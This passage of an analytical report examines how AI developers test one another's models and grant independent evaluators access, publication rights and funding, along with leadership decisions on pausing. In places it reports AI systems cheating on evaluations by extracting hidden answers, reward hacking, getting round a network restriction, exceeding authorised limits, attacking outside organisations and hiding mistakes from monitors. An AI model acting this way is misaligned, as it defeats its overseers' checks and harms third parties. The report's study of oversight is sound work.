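Both companies reported improvements soon afterwards, but neither clearly credited the exercise. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, invented fewer facts and was harder to misuse. The company attributed part of the progress on misuse to a new training method and said it was already working on sycophancy. GPT-5 came out about a month after the tests ended, which left little time to retrain it in response.

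Anthropic found that its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy. The company had also recently changed Claude's standing instructions in ways that should reduce sycophancy. Some of these changes may have been a response to OpenAI's findings, but Bowman and colleagues describe them only as progress on concerns that came up in both companies' tests.

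There is slightly better evidence that cross-testing led the companies to change their tests. Anthropic said evaluating OpenAI's models had helped it improve its tools, and OpenAI said it had re-examined some of its own evaluations. Neither gave a before-and-after example. In the terms used for other practices, the companies adopted and implemented cross-testing, but its effect is unproven. Each company could measure the effect by running the other's tests on its next model and publishing the old and new scores, along with the changes it made in between.

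### The proposed agreement of 2026

In September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had negotiated a more formal, legally binding agreement to test each other's models. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would get API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and both would promise not to keep the other's data.

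News outlets disagree about what happened to the deal:

| Account | Date | Status of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | 21 September | The companies "neared" a deal |
| Mint | 21 September | They are negotiating |
| Business Standard | 22 September | They are negotiating, and terms may change |
| 24/7 Wall St. | 24 September | They reached the contract stage, then abandoned it |

These four accounts are not independent. Mint relied on The Information, as did Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, for Business Standard. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) based its report of the deal's collapse on a podcast's summary of press coverage, which gave no reason for the collapse.

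The original wording suggests that the deal stalled. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes the idea as a solution from "the recent past" and dates it to before the summer's cybersecurity incidents. The Chinese summary also places the lawyers' discussions earlier in the year, although its headline says that talks are under way. None of these accounts describes a signed contract, so the companies probably came close but had not signed by late September. Talks may have resumed since. In November, OpenAI instead signed agreements with four independent evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the evaluators will see some unreleased models.

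The proposed terms reflect a problem that had already come up between the two companies. In early August 2025, between the joint tests and the reports on them, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using its coding tools. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude*, OpenAI had also been comparing Claude with its own models in coding, writing and safety, and using the results to adjust its models. OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry, and Anthropic promised to keep some access open for safety tests. The same answers can show that a rival's model is unsafe and help a company compete with it, so a promise to delete the data makes sense.

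A company that had to delete transcripts immediately, however, could not check a disputed result later. OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes by rereading transcripts. To allow such checks, the contract could let the company that owns the model, or a third party, keep a copy.

Excluding unreleased models made the deal less risky for both companies, but also less useful. Musk's proposal, made a week before The Information's report, goes further. As Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) describes it, rivals would get API access before a launch, run their own tests and warn the public if the developer left a serious problem unfixed. Musk expects the threat of lawsuits to make developers listen.

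Company lawyers may see that threat as a reason to stay out. Ehsan argues that the first developer to join creates a written record of risks it knew about, while competitors who stay out have no such record. He concludes that cross-testing probably can't remain voluntary. This seems too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic did it voluntarily in 2025, and a developer's own tests also leave written records. But an ignored warning from a competitor would be harder to explain in court than a worrying internal result.

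Competition law could also be an obstacle. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI), alleging that they agreed to slow AI development. Testing a rival's public model is quite different from agreeing to slow development. But if developers agreed to hold back a model until their rivals approved it, that would look much more like the agreement alleged in the complaint.

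### Why two near-equals went first

Cross-testing is a trade, so each side needs something the other wants. OpenAI and Anthropic each had tests worth exchanging, a model worth testing, and something to lose if the other treated it unfairly.

The first condition held because both companies had large safety teams that had made different choices. Bowman and colleagues point out that no single team can explore every useful scenario. The second condition held because both companies' models were widely used and near the frontier. In September 2026, Musk still described them as very close in capability.

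The third condition probably did most to keep the reports fair. If Anthropic had exaggerated GPT-4.1's failings, OpenAI could have done the same to Claude, and the same customers and journalists would have read both reports. Both reports contain corrections in the rival's favour. OpenAI explained that its grader had been too harsh on Claude, and Anthropic blamed its own set-up for the OpenAI models' trouble with tools. Careful researchers might have made these corrections anyway, and one exercise can't show whether the reason was care or fear of retaliation.

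### A large developer and a small one

If OpenAI and Arcee, the start-up with about 30 employees, repeated the exercise, Arcee would probably have few tests that OpenAI lacked. It might know a specialist field well. However, eight researchers signed Anthropic's report, and Arcee could hardly spare that many.

Testing Arcee's model would be valuable to the public, because nobody can recall an open model's weights after release. But Arcee could not bargain with access to it, because OpenAI can already download and test the model without permission. Anyone testing OpenAI's commercial models with relaxed filters would still need OpenAI's cooperation.

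The third condition fails most seriously. A harsh report from OpenAI could frighten Arcee's investors, but one from Arcee would do OpenAI less harm because it would be one of many. Arcee would still have some power, since a well-documented flaw would embarrass OpenAI whoever found it. But a large developer can also withdraw access that a small one needs. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew access from Windsurf, a coding start-up, amid rumours that OpenAI might buy it.

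A large developer may also gain commercially from finding faults in open models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, told the site that many safety concerns are sincere but that commercial interests also matter. Some people would therefore be suspicious of even an accurate report from OpenAI on a cheaper competitor.

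### What a neutral go-between could restore

A neutral organisation could collect tests from several developers, run the same tests on every model, let each developer check the settings for its own model, and publish all the results together. The table compares this with direct exchanges.

| Condition | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Arcee | OpenAI and Arcee, with a go-between |
|---|---|---|---|
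| Tests worth exchanging | Yes | Mostly on OpenAI's side | Arcee need not supply any |
| A model worth testing | Yes | Yes, but Arcee has no access to trade | Yes, on the public's behalf |
| Something to lose from unfairness | Both | Mostly Arcee | Neither controls the other's report |

Having a go-between would not in itself give OpenAI a reason to take part, because OpenAI would supply most of the tests and get little back. This may matter less because Anthropic has already released several of its tests for anyone to use, including the sabotage test and the blackmail scenarios. Bowman and colleagues expect open release to reach more developers than closely coordinated exercises, which they expect to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. Small developers would still need staff to run the tests, or a go-between to run them for them.

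A go-between would also save work as the number of companies grows. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, Musk wants his own company, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese developers to test one another. If nine companies each released one model, testing one another's would take 72 evaluations, whereas a go-between with a common set of tests could do it in nine.

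Fear of leaks would limit how much a go-between could examine. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to another, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A go-between could still test both companies' models through an API, but it might need separate staff for each company to compare their internal safeguards.

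Cross-testing has not yet included the developers that would find it hardest to arrange. The 2025 exercise included no small, open-weight or Chinese company, and the proposed agreement would not have included any either. Musk's plan would include Chinese developers, but he said his rivals had not accepted it. Relations between some of these companies are also poor. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly trying to extract Claude's capabilities, so Anthropic seems unlikely to relax Claude's filters for Alibaba's testers.

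The closest thing to a wider exercise is the testing done by Gray Swan, a start-up that covers models from large, open-weight and Chinese developers. One of its tests measures *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), did worse.

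Google ranked very differently in another test, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to read. Its Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model, with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the least resistant, at 94.3%. The two tests used different Gemini models, so even a neutral tester can't sum up a company with one score.

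Gray Swan says that it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It has also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, one of the companies it scores. Nvidia's poor scores suggest that Gray Swan wasn't protecting it. But a go-between that needs developers' expertise, money or access will have to show repeatedly that it treats them all alike.

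## How independent evaluators gain access to companies

Anyone can test a public model, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, remove a model's filters or read internal records, and the developer can attach conditions. A typical evaluation has seven stages: choice of evaluator, contract, access, testing, company review, publication and repair. A powerful developer can influence every stage, including testing.

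### Government institutes

OpenAI gave the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes a limited period to test its o1 model before releasing it in December 2024. The American institute is part of NIST, the US standards agency. As NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* explains, each institute ran its own tests of o1's abilities in hacking, biology and software development, and they compared it with other models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Before the launch, they told OpenAI what they had found.

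The US and UK institutes got different results when they tested o1's hacking skills. On 40 public challenges, the US institute found that o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. On the UK institute's apprentice-level tasks, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. The version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools, so the institutes adapted their set-up and warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. A developer can therefore unintentionally make a model look less capable than it is by handing over an unfinished version.

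UK AISI, the British institute, has argued that it needs enough time to check its results and report back before a launch. It has also suggested that companies guarantee not to log its tests. A company that kept the questions could train its next model to answer them.

The US institute now has agreements with five developers. In May 2026 the institute, then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024 and renegotiated their terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Microsoft made a similar agreement with the UK institute, as Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft,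 xAI* reports.

The five don't include Meta, Amazon or any small developer, although Tom's Hardware describes them as every major US frontier lab. The o1 exercise didn't cover a smaller developer's model either. Staff time is a more likely limit than permission, because an institute can download an open-weight model and test it without an agreement. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, published guidance on evaluation methods, which should make it easier for several countries to divide the work. But some of the methods it covers are expensive. To find out whether a model helps people do a dangerous task, for example, an institute may have to recruit volunteers and compare those who use the model with those who don't.

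Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they depend on politicians. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of directing the US institute after four days, and White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that staff at the institute were reporting informally to a White House office. In August the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check whether the government applies it equally to every company.

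### Choosing an evaluator and agreeing the terms

A developer normally picks its own private evaluators and can turn away one that asks for too much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows what an evaluator may offer to keep companies participating. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. Each company could withdraw without a public announcement until it approved the release of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. But METR might have had fewer participants without this option.

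Pressure for stronger terms grew after the Hugging Face intrusion. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that no independent institution would have discovered the recent incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This goes a little too far, because outsiders discovered both the Hugging Face attack and the agents on the German wiki, though none of them could see inside the company.

In September, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company. More than 100 researchers soon signed a public letter on what independence should mean. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said a frontier developer should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. They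 also called for protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. Neither chief executive's promise included all these conditions.

### Access and testing

METR had already tried embedding on a small scale. One of its staff spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and METR published an account in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, each sending one researcher. CNA reports that the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

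Access is less useful when it comes late. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but they spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

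OpenAI's next agreements, signed with four evaluators on 16 November, allow for longer work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the terms at length. A dash in the table means thezvi gives no figure.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Time | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
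| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) | – | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | – | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

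If Apollo's team works full time, it will put in about 17 times as many hours as the two researchers in the summer pilot, but its access is still well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

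OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, which is a reasonable defence of a first attempt. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people outside the list, but an employee with something worrying to report may not want the company to know about the conversation in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had recently dismissed, concluded that the company was quietly dropping Altman's promise.

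OpenAI also limited the subject matter, acknowledging that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates security risks or threatens intellectual property, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. An evaluator could therefore do excellent work within these limits and still not know whether the company would delay a dangerous launch.

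### Review and publication

Evaluators often need the company's approval before they publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its evaluators worked under confidentiality agreements and needed prior approval. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under the same arrangement in June. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change any conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

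That evaluation also shows how much can depend on an evaluator's freedom to explain a result. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, if it left out the cheating attempts. METR published all three figures and said that none was reliable. A company that controlled the report could have published only the figure that suited it, without stating anything false.

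Readers got much less information from the summer pilot at OpenAI. METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page internal report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

Publication rights became a public dispute in October, while Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with evaluators. In September Amodei had written that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently changed its position in some talks.

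Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of any report. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

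These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can give up the right to approve a report and still remove a confidential sentence from it. A contract that Reuters saw barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. But a trade secret can also be the best evidence of a risk. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training may be valuable to competitors but may also explain why the model cheats.

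Apollo's November terms deal with part of this problem. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can still report the refusal.

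Evaluators also hold back when the company has no formal veto. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but had worried about deterring other developers from inviting investigators. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but those comparisons would have been useful to a reader choosing between two developers.

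### Repair

An evaluation reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. In July 2025, for example, the US institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This is clearer evidence of an effect than most shared safety practices have produced, although the account comes from the company.

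After the 2026 pilot, OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Because a company decides whether to invite evaluators back, it also decides whether anyone outside can check its fixes. The original contract could avoid this by including a second round of tests. In that round, the evaluators would need to try new attacks as well as the old ones, since a quick patch may stop only the exact attack they reported.

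### Payment and divided loyalties

The two companies' embedded evaluators have very different sources of money. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

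Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with the researchers' letter, which opposes evaluators having other significant business with the developers they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing an evaluation contract, which should help its staff to be frank. But a harsh report could damage its much wider business of selling and installing Claude.

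METR, by contrast, says it takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees. It does use large amounts of free computing credit from developers. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Independent funding also can't remove the pressure of needing access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that developers have leverage over evaluators because they can control this access.

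Goodfire's position is less clear. Thezvi says that its new role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Turning down such an offer would suggest that Goodfire values its independence, and its work may help OpenAI repair models quickly. But people who help debug a model may find it harder to judge it impartially.

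Limits on working for rivals can strengthen or weaken an evaluator's independence. Accenture's agreement with Anthropic is non-exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. If the proposed rule against working inside two developers at once applied only to individual staff, Accenture could comply by creating separate teams. If it covered whole organisations, METR could not work inside OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, and each evaluator would depend more heavily on one client.

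### What an evaluation costs a small company

If a thorough evaluation costs an assumed $2 million, including the time of the company's own staff, the same requirement can be trivial for one company and a serious expense for another.

| Annual revenue | Cost of one evaluation as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.02% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $20 million | 10% |

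The burden on the smallest company is 500 times as heavy as on the largest. If the smallest company released three models a year and paid for an evaluation of each, it would spend 30% of its revenue on evaluations. The true gap is probably smaller, because a start-up may have fewer models, internal agents and records to examine. But some of the work hardly shrinks, because the evaluator still has to build dangerous tests safely and the lawyers still have to agree a contract.

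Pooled funding would nearly remove the difference in cost relative to revenue. If the companies at the top and bottom of the table split the $4 million cost of their two evaluations in proportion to revenue, each would pay about 0.04% of its revenue. The small company would pay about $8,000, and the large one's bill would almost double, to just under $4 million. The large company might object to paying for a competitor's evaluation, so a voluntary pool could be hard to sustain. The small company would also still need engineers to answer the evaluator's questions. If two of Arcee's roughly 30 employees spent a month doing this, they would use about 7% of the company's working time that month.

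### Who evaluates the other developers

The best-known evaluators are few and fairly small, and their recent work has focused on the most prominent companies. METR's list of updates includes eight assessments of individual companies from March to early November 2026, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. The list leaves out some work, such as the Hugging Face investigation. METR has also done pilot assessments with three other large companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

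It makes sense to start with frontier developers because their models are among the most capable, they run many agents internally, and a single fix can protect a very large number of users. But this leaves nobody clearly responsible for evaluating a small developer like Arcee, which can't offer an evaluator as much publicity or new knowledge about frontier models and may not be able to pay.

Staff are probably scarcer than money now. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough for 35 evaluations at the assumed price. But its website names only 25 technical staff, enough for four teams the size of the one Apollo is sending to OpenAI, with nobody left for research. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who sees money as the main problem because evaluators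 need a viable business model. He may be right about the field as a whole, since most evaluators have no donors on METR's scale and experienced people need secure jobs.

Outsiders such as Gray Swan can test a small developer's open-weight models without an invitation. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where speakers called for legal protection for outside evaluators, including safe harbours. Such protection could encourage researchers to examine models that nobody has hired them to test. But they would still learn little about the developer's training data, computer security or plans for its next release, and they couldn't make the developer fix the problems they found.

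### When several developers share an evaluator

A shared evaluator saves companies from building the same tests separately, but it can also make the same mistake at all of them. ITPro identified the testing firm Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests, the misconfiguration was an unintended internet connection. Although the three developers differ in leadership and business model, the cause lay partly with their shared supplier, so comparing their internal policies would miss it.

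In a simple example, four developers each hire a different contractor, and each contractor has a 5% chance of setting up its tests wrongly. The chance that at least one developer has a problem is about 19%, but the chance that all four do is less than one in 100,000. If all four hire the same contractor and use the same set-up, the chance of any problem falls to 5%, but any problem affects all four. The average number of affected developers is the same in both cases, but with sharing, failures happen less often and affect more developers at once.

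An evaluator that works for several developers is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. METR also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents hacked third parties during them.

Developers can reduce these risks by having a second team check the network connections before a test starts. A contractor that discovers a mistake at one client should tell its other clients immediately, since they may be running the same test. A strict confidentiality clause could prevent this, so the contract needs an exception for faults in the tests.

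## How leadership and internal authority change the result

An evaluator can find a serious flaw a week before a launch and still change nothing. The finding has to reach someone inside the company who has the authority to act on it and can use that authority without losing their job.

Suppose Apollo discovers that an unreleased OpenAI model hides its mistakes from monitors. One executive needs to be responsible for the problem, or each team may assume that another is handling it. That executive needs the power to delay the release, since otherwise they can only advise colleagues who want to launch on time. The board should see the original evidence, because it can overrule the chief executive and a summary from the chief executive's staff may leave out the worst findings. Employees who think managers have ignored the problem need a protected way to escalate it. Engineers need time to fix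 the model, which they won't have if the company has already assigned them all to the next one.

A warning can also reach people with the power to act and still change nothing, which may have happened at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 Democratic members of Congress sent to Altman in October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this third-hand account is right, a better reporting channel would not have helped, because the executives heard the warning and chose speed.

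What the employees wanted was probably feasible. OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the attack. But a replay is an easier test than a live attack because the engineers already knew what had happened.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a private lawsuit, alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team to rush out GPT-4o, and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week. If the plaintiff's claims are true, OpenAI's safety team could object to a launch but couldn't delay or stop it.

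### What leaders said and what their companies did

In 2026 several leaders spoke publicly about *pacing*, or slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading developers signed a letter calling for it in July, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Dario Amodei published an essay in favour on 12 September. Altman agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested three days later that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

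| Leader | Position in September 2026 | What the company did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Developers should pace the frontier | Dropped a pledge to pause in February, then paused some risky work in the summer |
| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed with Amodei | Paused some training in August, stopped much more in September and shelved a model |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | Agreed with Amodei and proposed cross-testing | Had failed to return the Future of Life Institute's safety survey earlier in the year |
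| Zuckerberg, Meta | No industry-wide slowdown needed | Delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns |

Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while a less careful rival was level with it, the rival would reach the next capability first and the public might be no safer. The drawback is that if Anthropic and OpenAI are as close as Musk says, the new policy lets Anthropic continue just when both companies are racing.

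Anthropic did pause some work later in the year, though no pledge required it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. This was much narrower than a pause in development, but it still suggests that the text of a safety framework is a poor guide to what a company will do, which may be more or less than the text requires.

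OpenAI paused more of its work. For two weeks in August, it stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. Later that month, after an agent got round a network restriction during training, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The members of Congress asked Altman to keep the wider pause until independent oversight was in place.

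Zuckerberg's position is consistent with Meta's conduct, since a company can delay its own model and still think rivals should decide for themselves. But a company that delays alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Meta's delay did not protect the public from other companies' models. Coordination would reduce the risk of losing customers, although it could also benefit the leading companies commercially. If everyone slowed down equally, Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their lead, while Meta would have less chance to catch up. Commercial interest explains Musk's support for coordination less well, because his company was also trying to catch up.

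### Conviction, competition, law and publicity

Competition is probably a better explanation than leaders' personalities for why developers weakened their promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all retreated from promises to pause, although their leaders publicly disagree about how dangerous AI is and how fast to build it.

Legal pressure is harder to assess. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, and its attorney general wants the court to hold Altman personally liable, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Personal liability should matter to a chief executive, but OpenAI did not pause training until August. The delay is weak evidence against legal pressure as the cause of the pause, because Florida's case is about ChatGPT's effects on its users, which pausing the training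 of agents would not address. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena in September, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That investigation came too late to cause the August pause but may have contributed to the wider pause.

Publicity and conviction are almost impossible to separate as reasons for these pauses. The July attack embarrassed OpenAI and also gave it new information about how its agents behaved. A leader who cared only about reputation and one who cared only about safety would both have had good reasons to pause in August. The same is true of Anthropic, which paused after finding that its models had broken into three organisations.

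OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of conviction, because the company acted on a result from its own tests before the model could harm any customers. But OpenAI was already under close scrutiny, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it waited. A stronger case would be a company that delayed its main product because of a finding no outsider knew about. Outsiders would rarely hear of such a case, so the public record probably makes leaders look more reactive than they are.

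### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date. Two of the researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood's outside inquiry.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. Over the summer, the three researchers argued against new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue such designs, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but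 revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
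| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The reasons were a pretext to punish them for speaking up or working with outsiders |
| Contact with Greenblatt | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason | They shared nothing confidential, and Balesni had permission to discuss his proposal |
| Wang's access to an executive's e-mail | The access itself was not the problem | She had asked the company to remove it, opened one e-mail by mistake and reported this |
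| Explanation given | Employment matters are generally private | They never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled |

Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking anything to The Information. OpenAI's research leaders defended the firings in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

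Each side has some support. A company can legitimately protect its model designs, and the dismissed staff had been criticising OpenAI openly. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. So the company tolerated public criticism, at least for a while. But it dismissed three prominent internal critics at once and has not told the public exactly what they did wrong. The researchers say it has not told them either. Both explanations could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced more gently against someone else.

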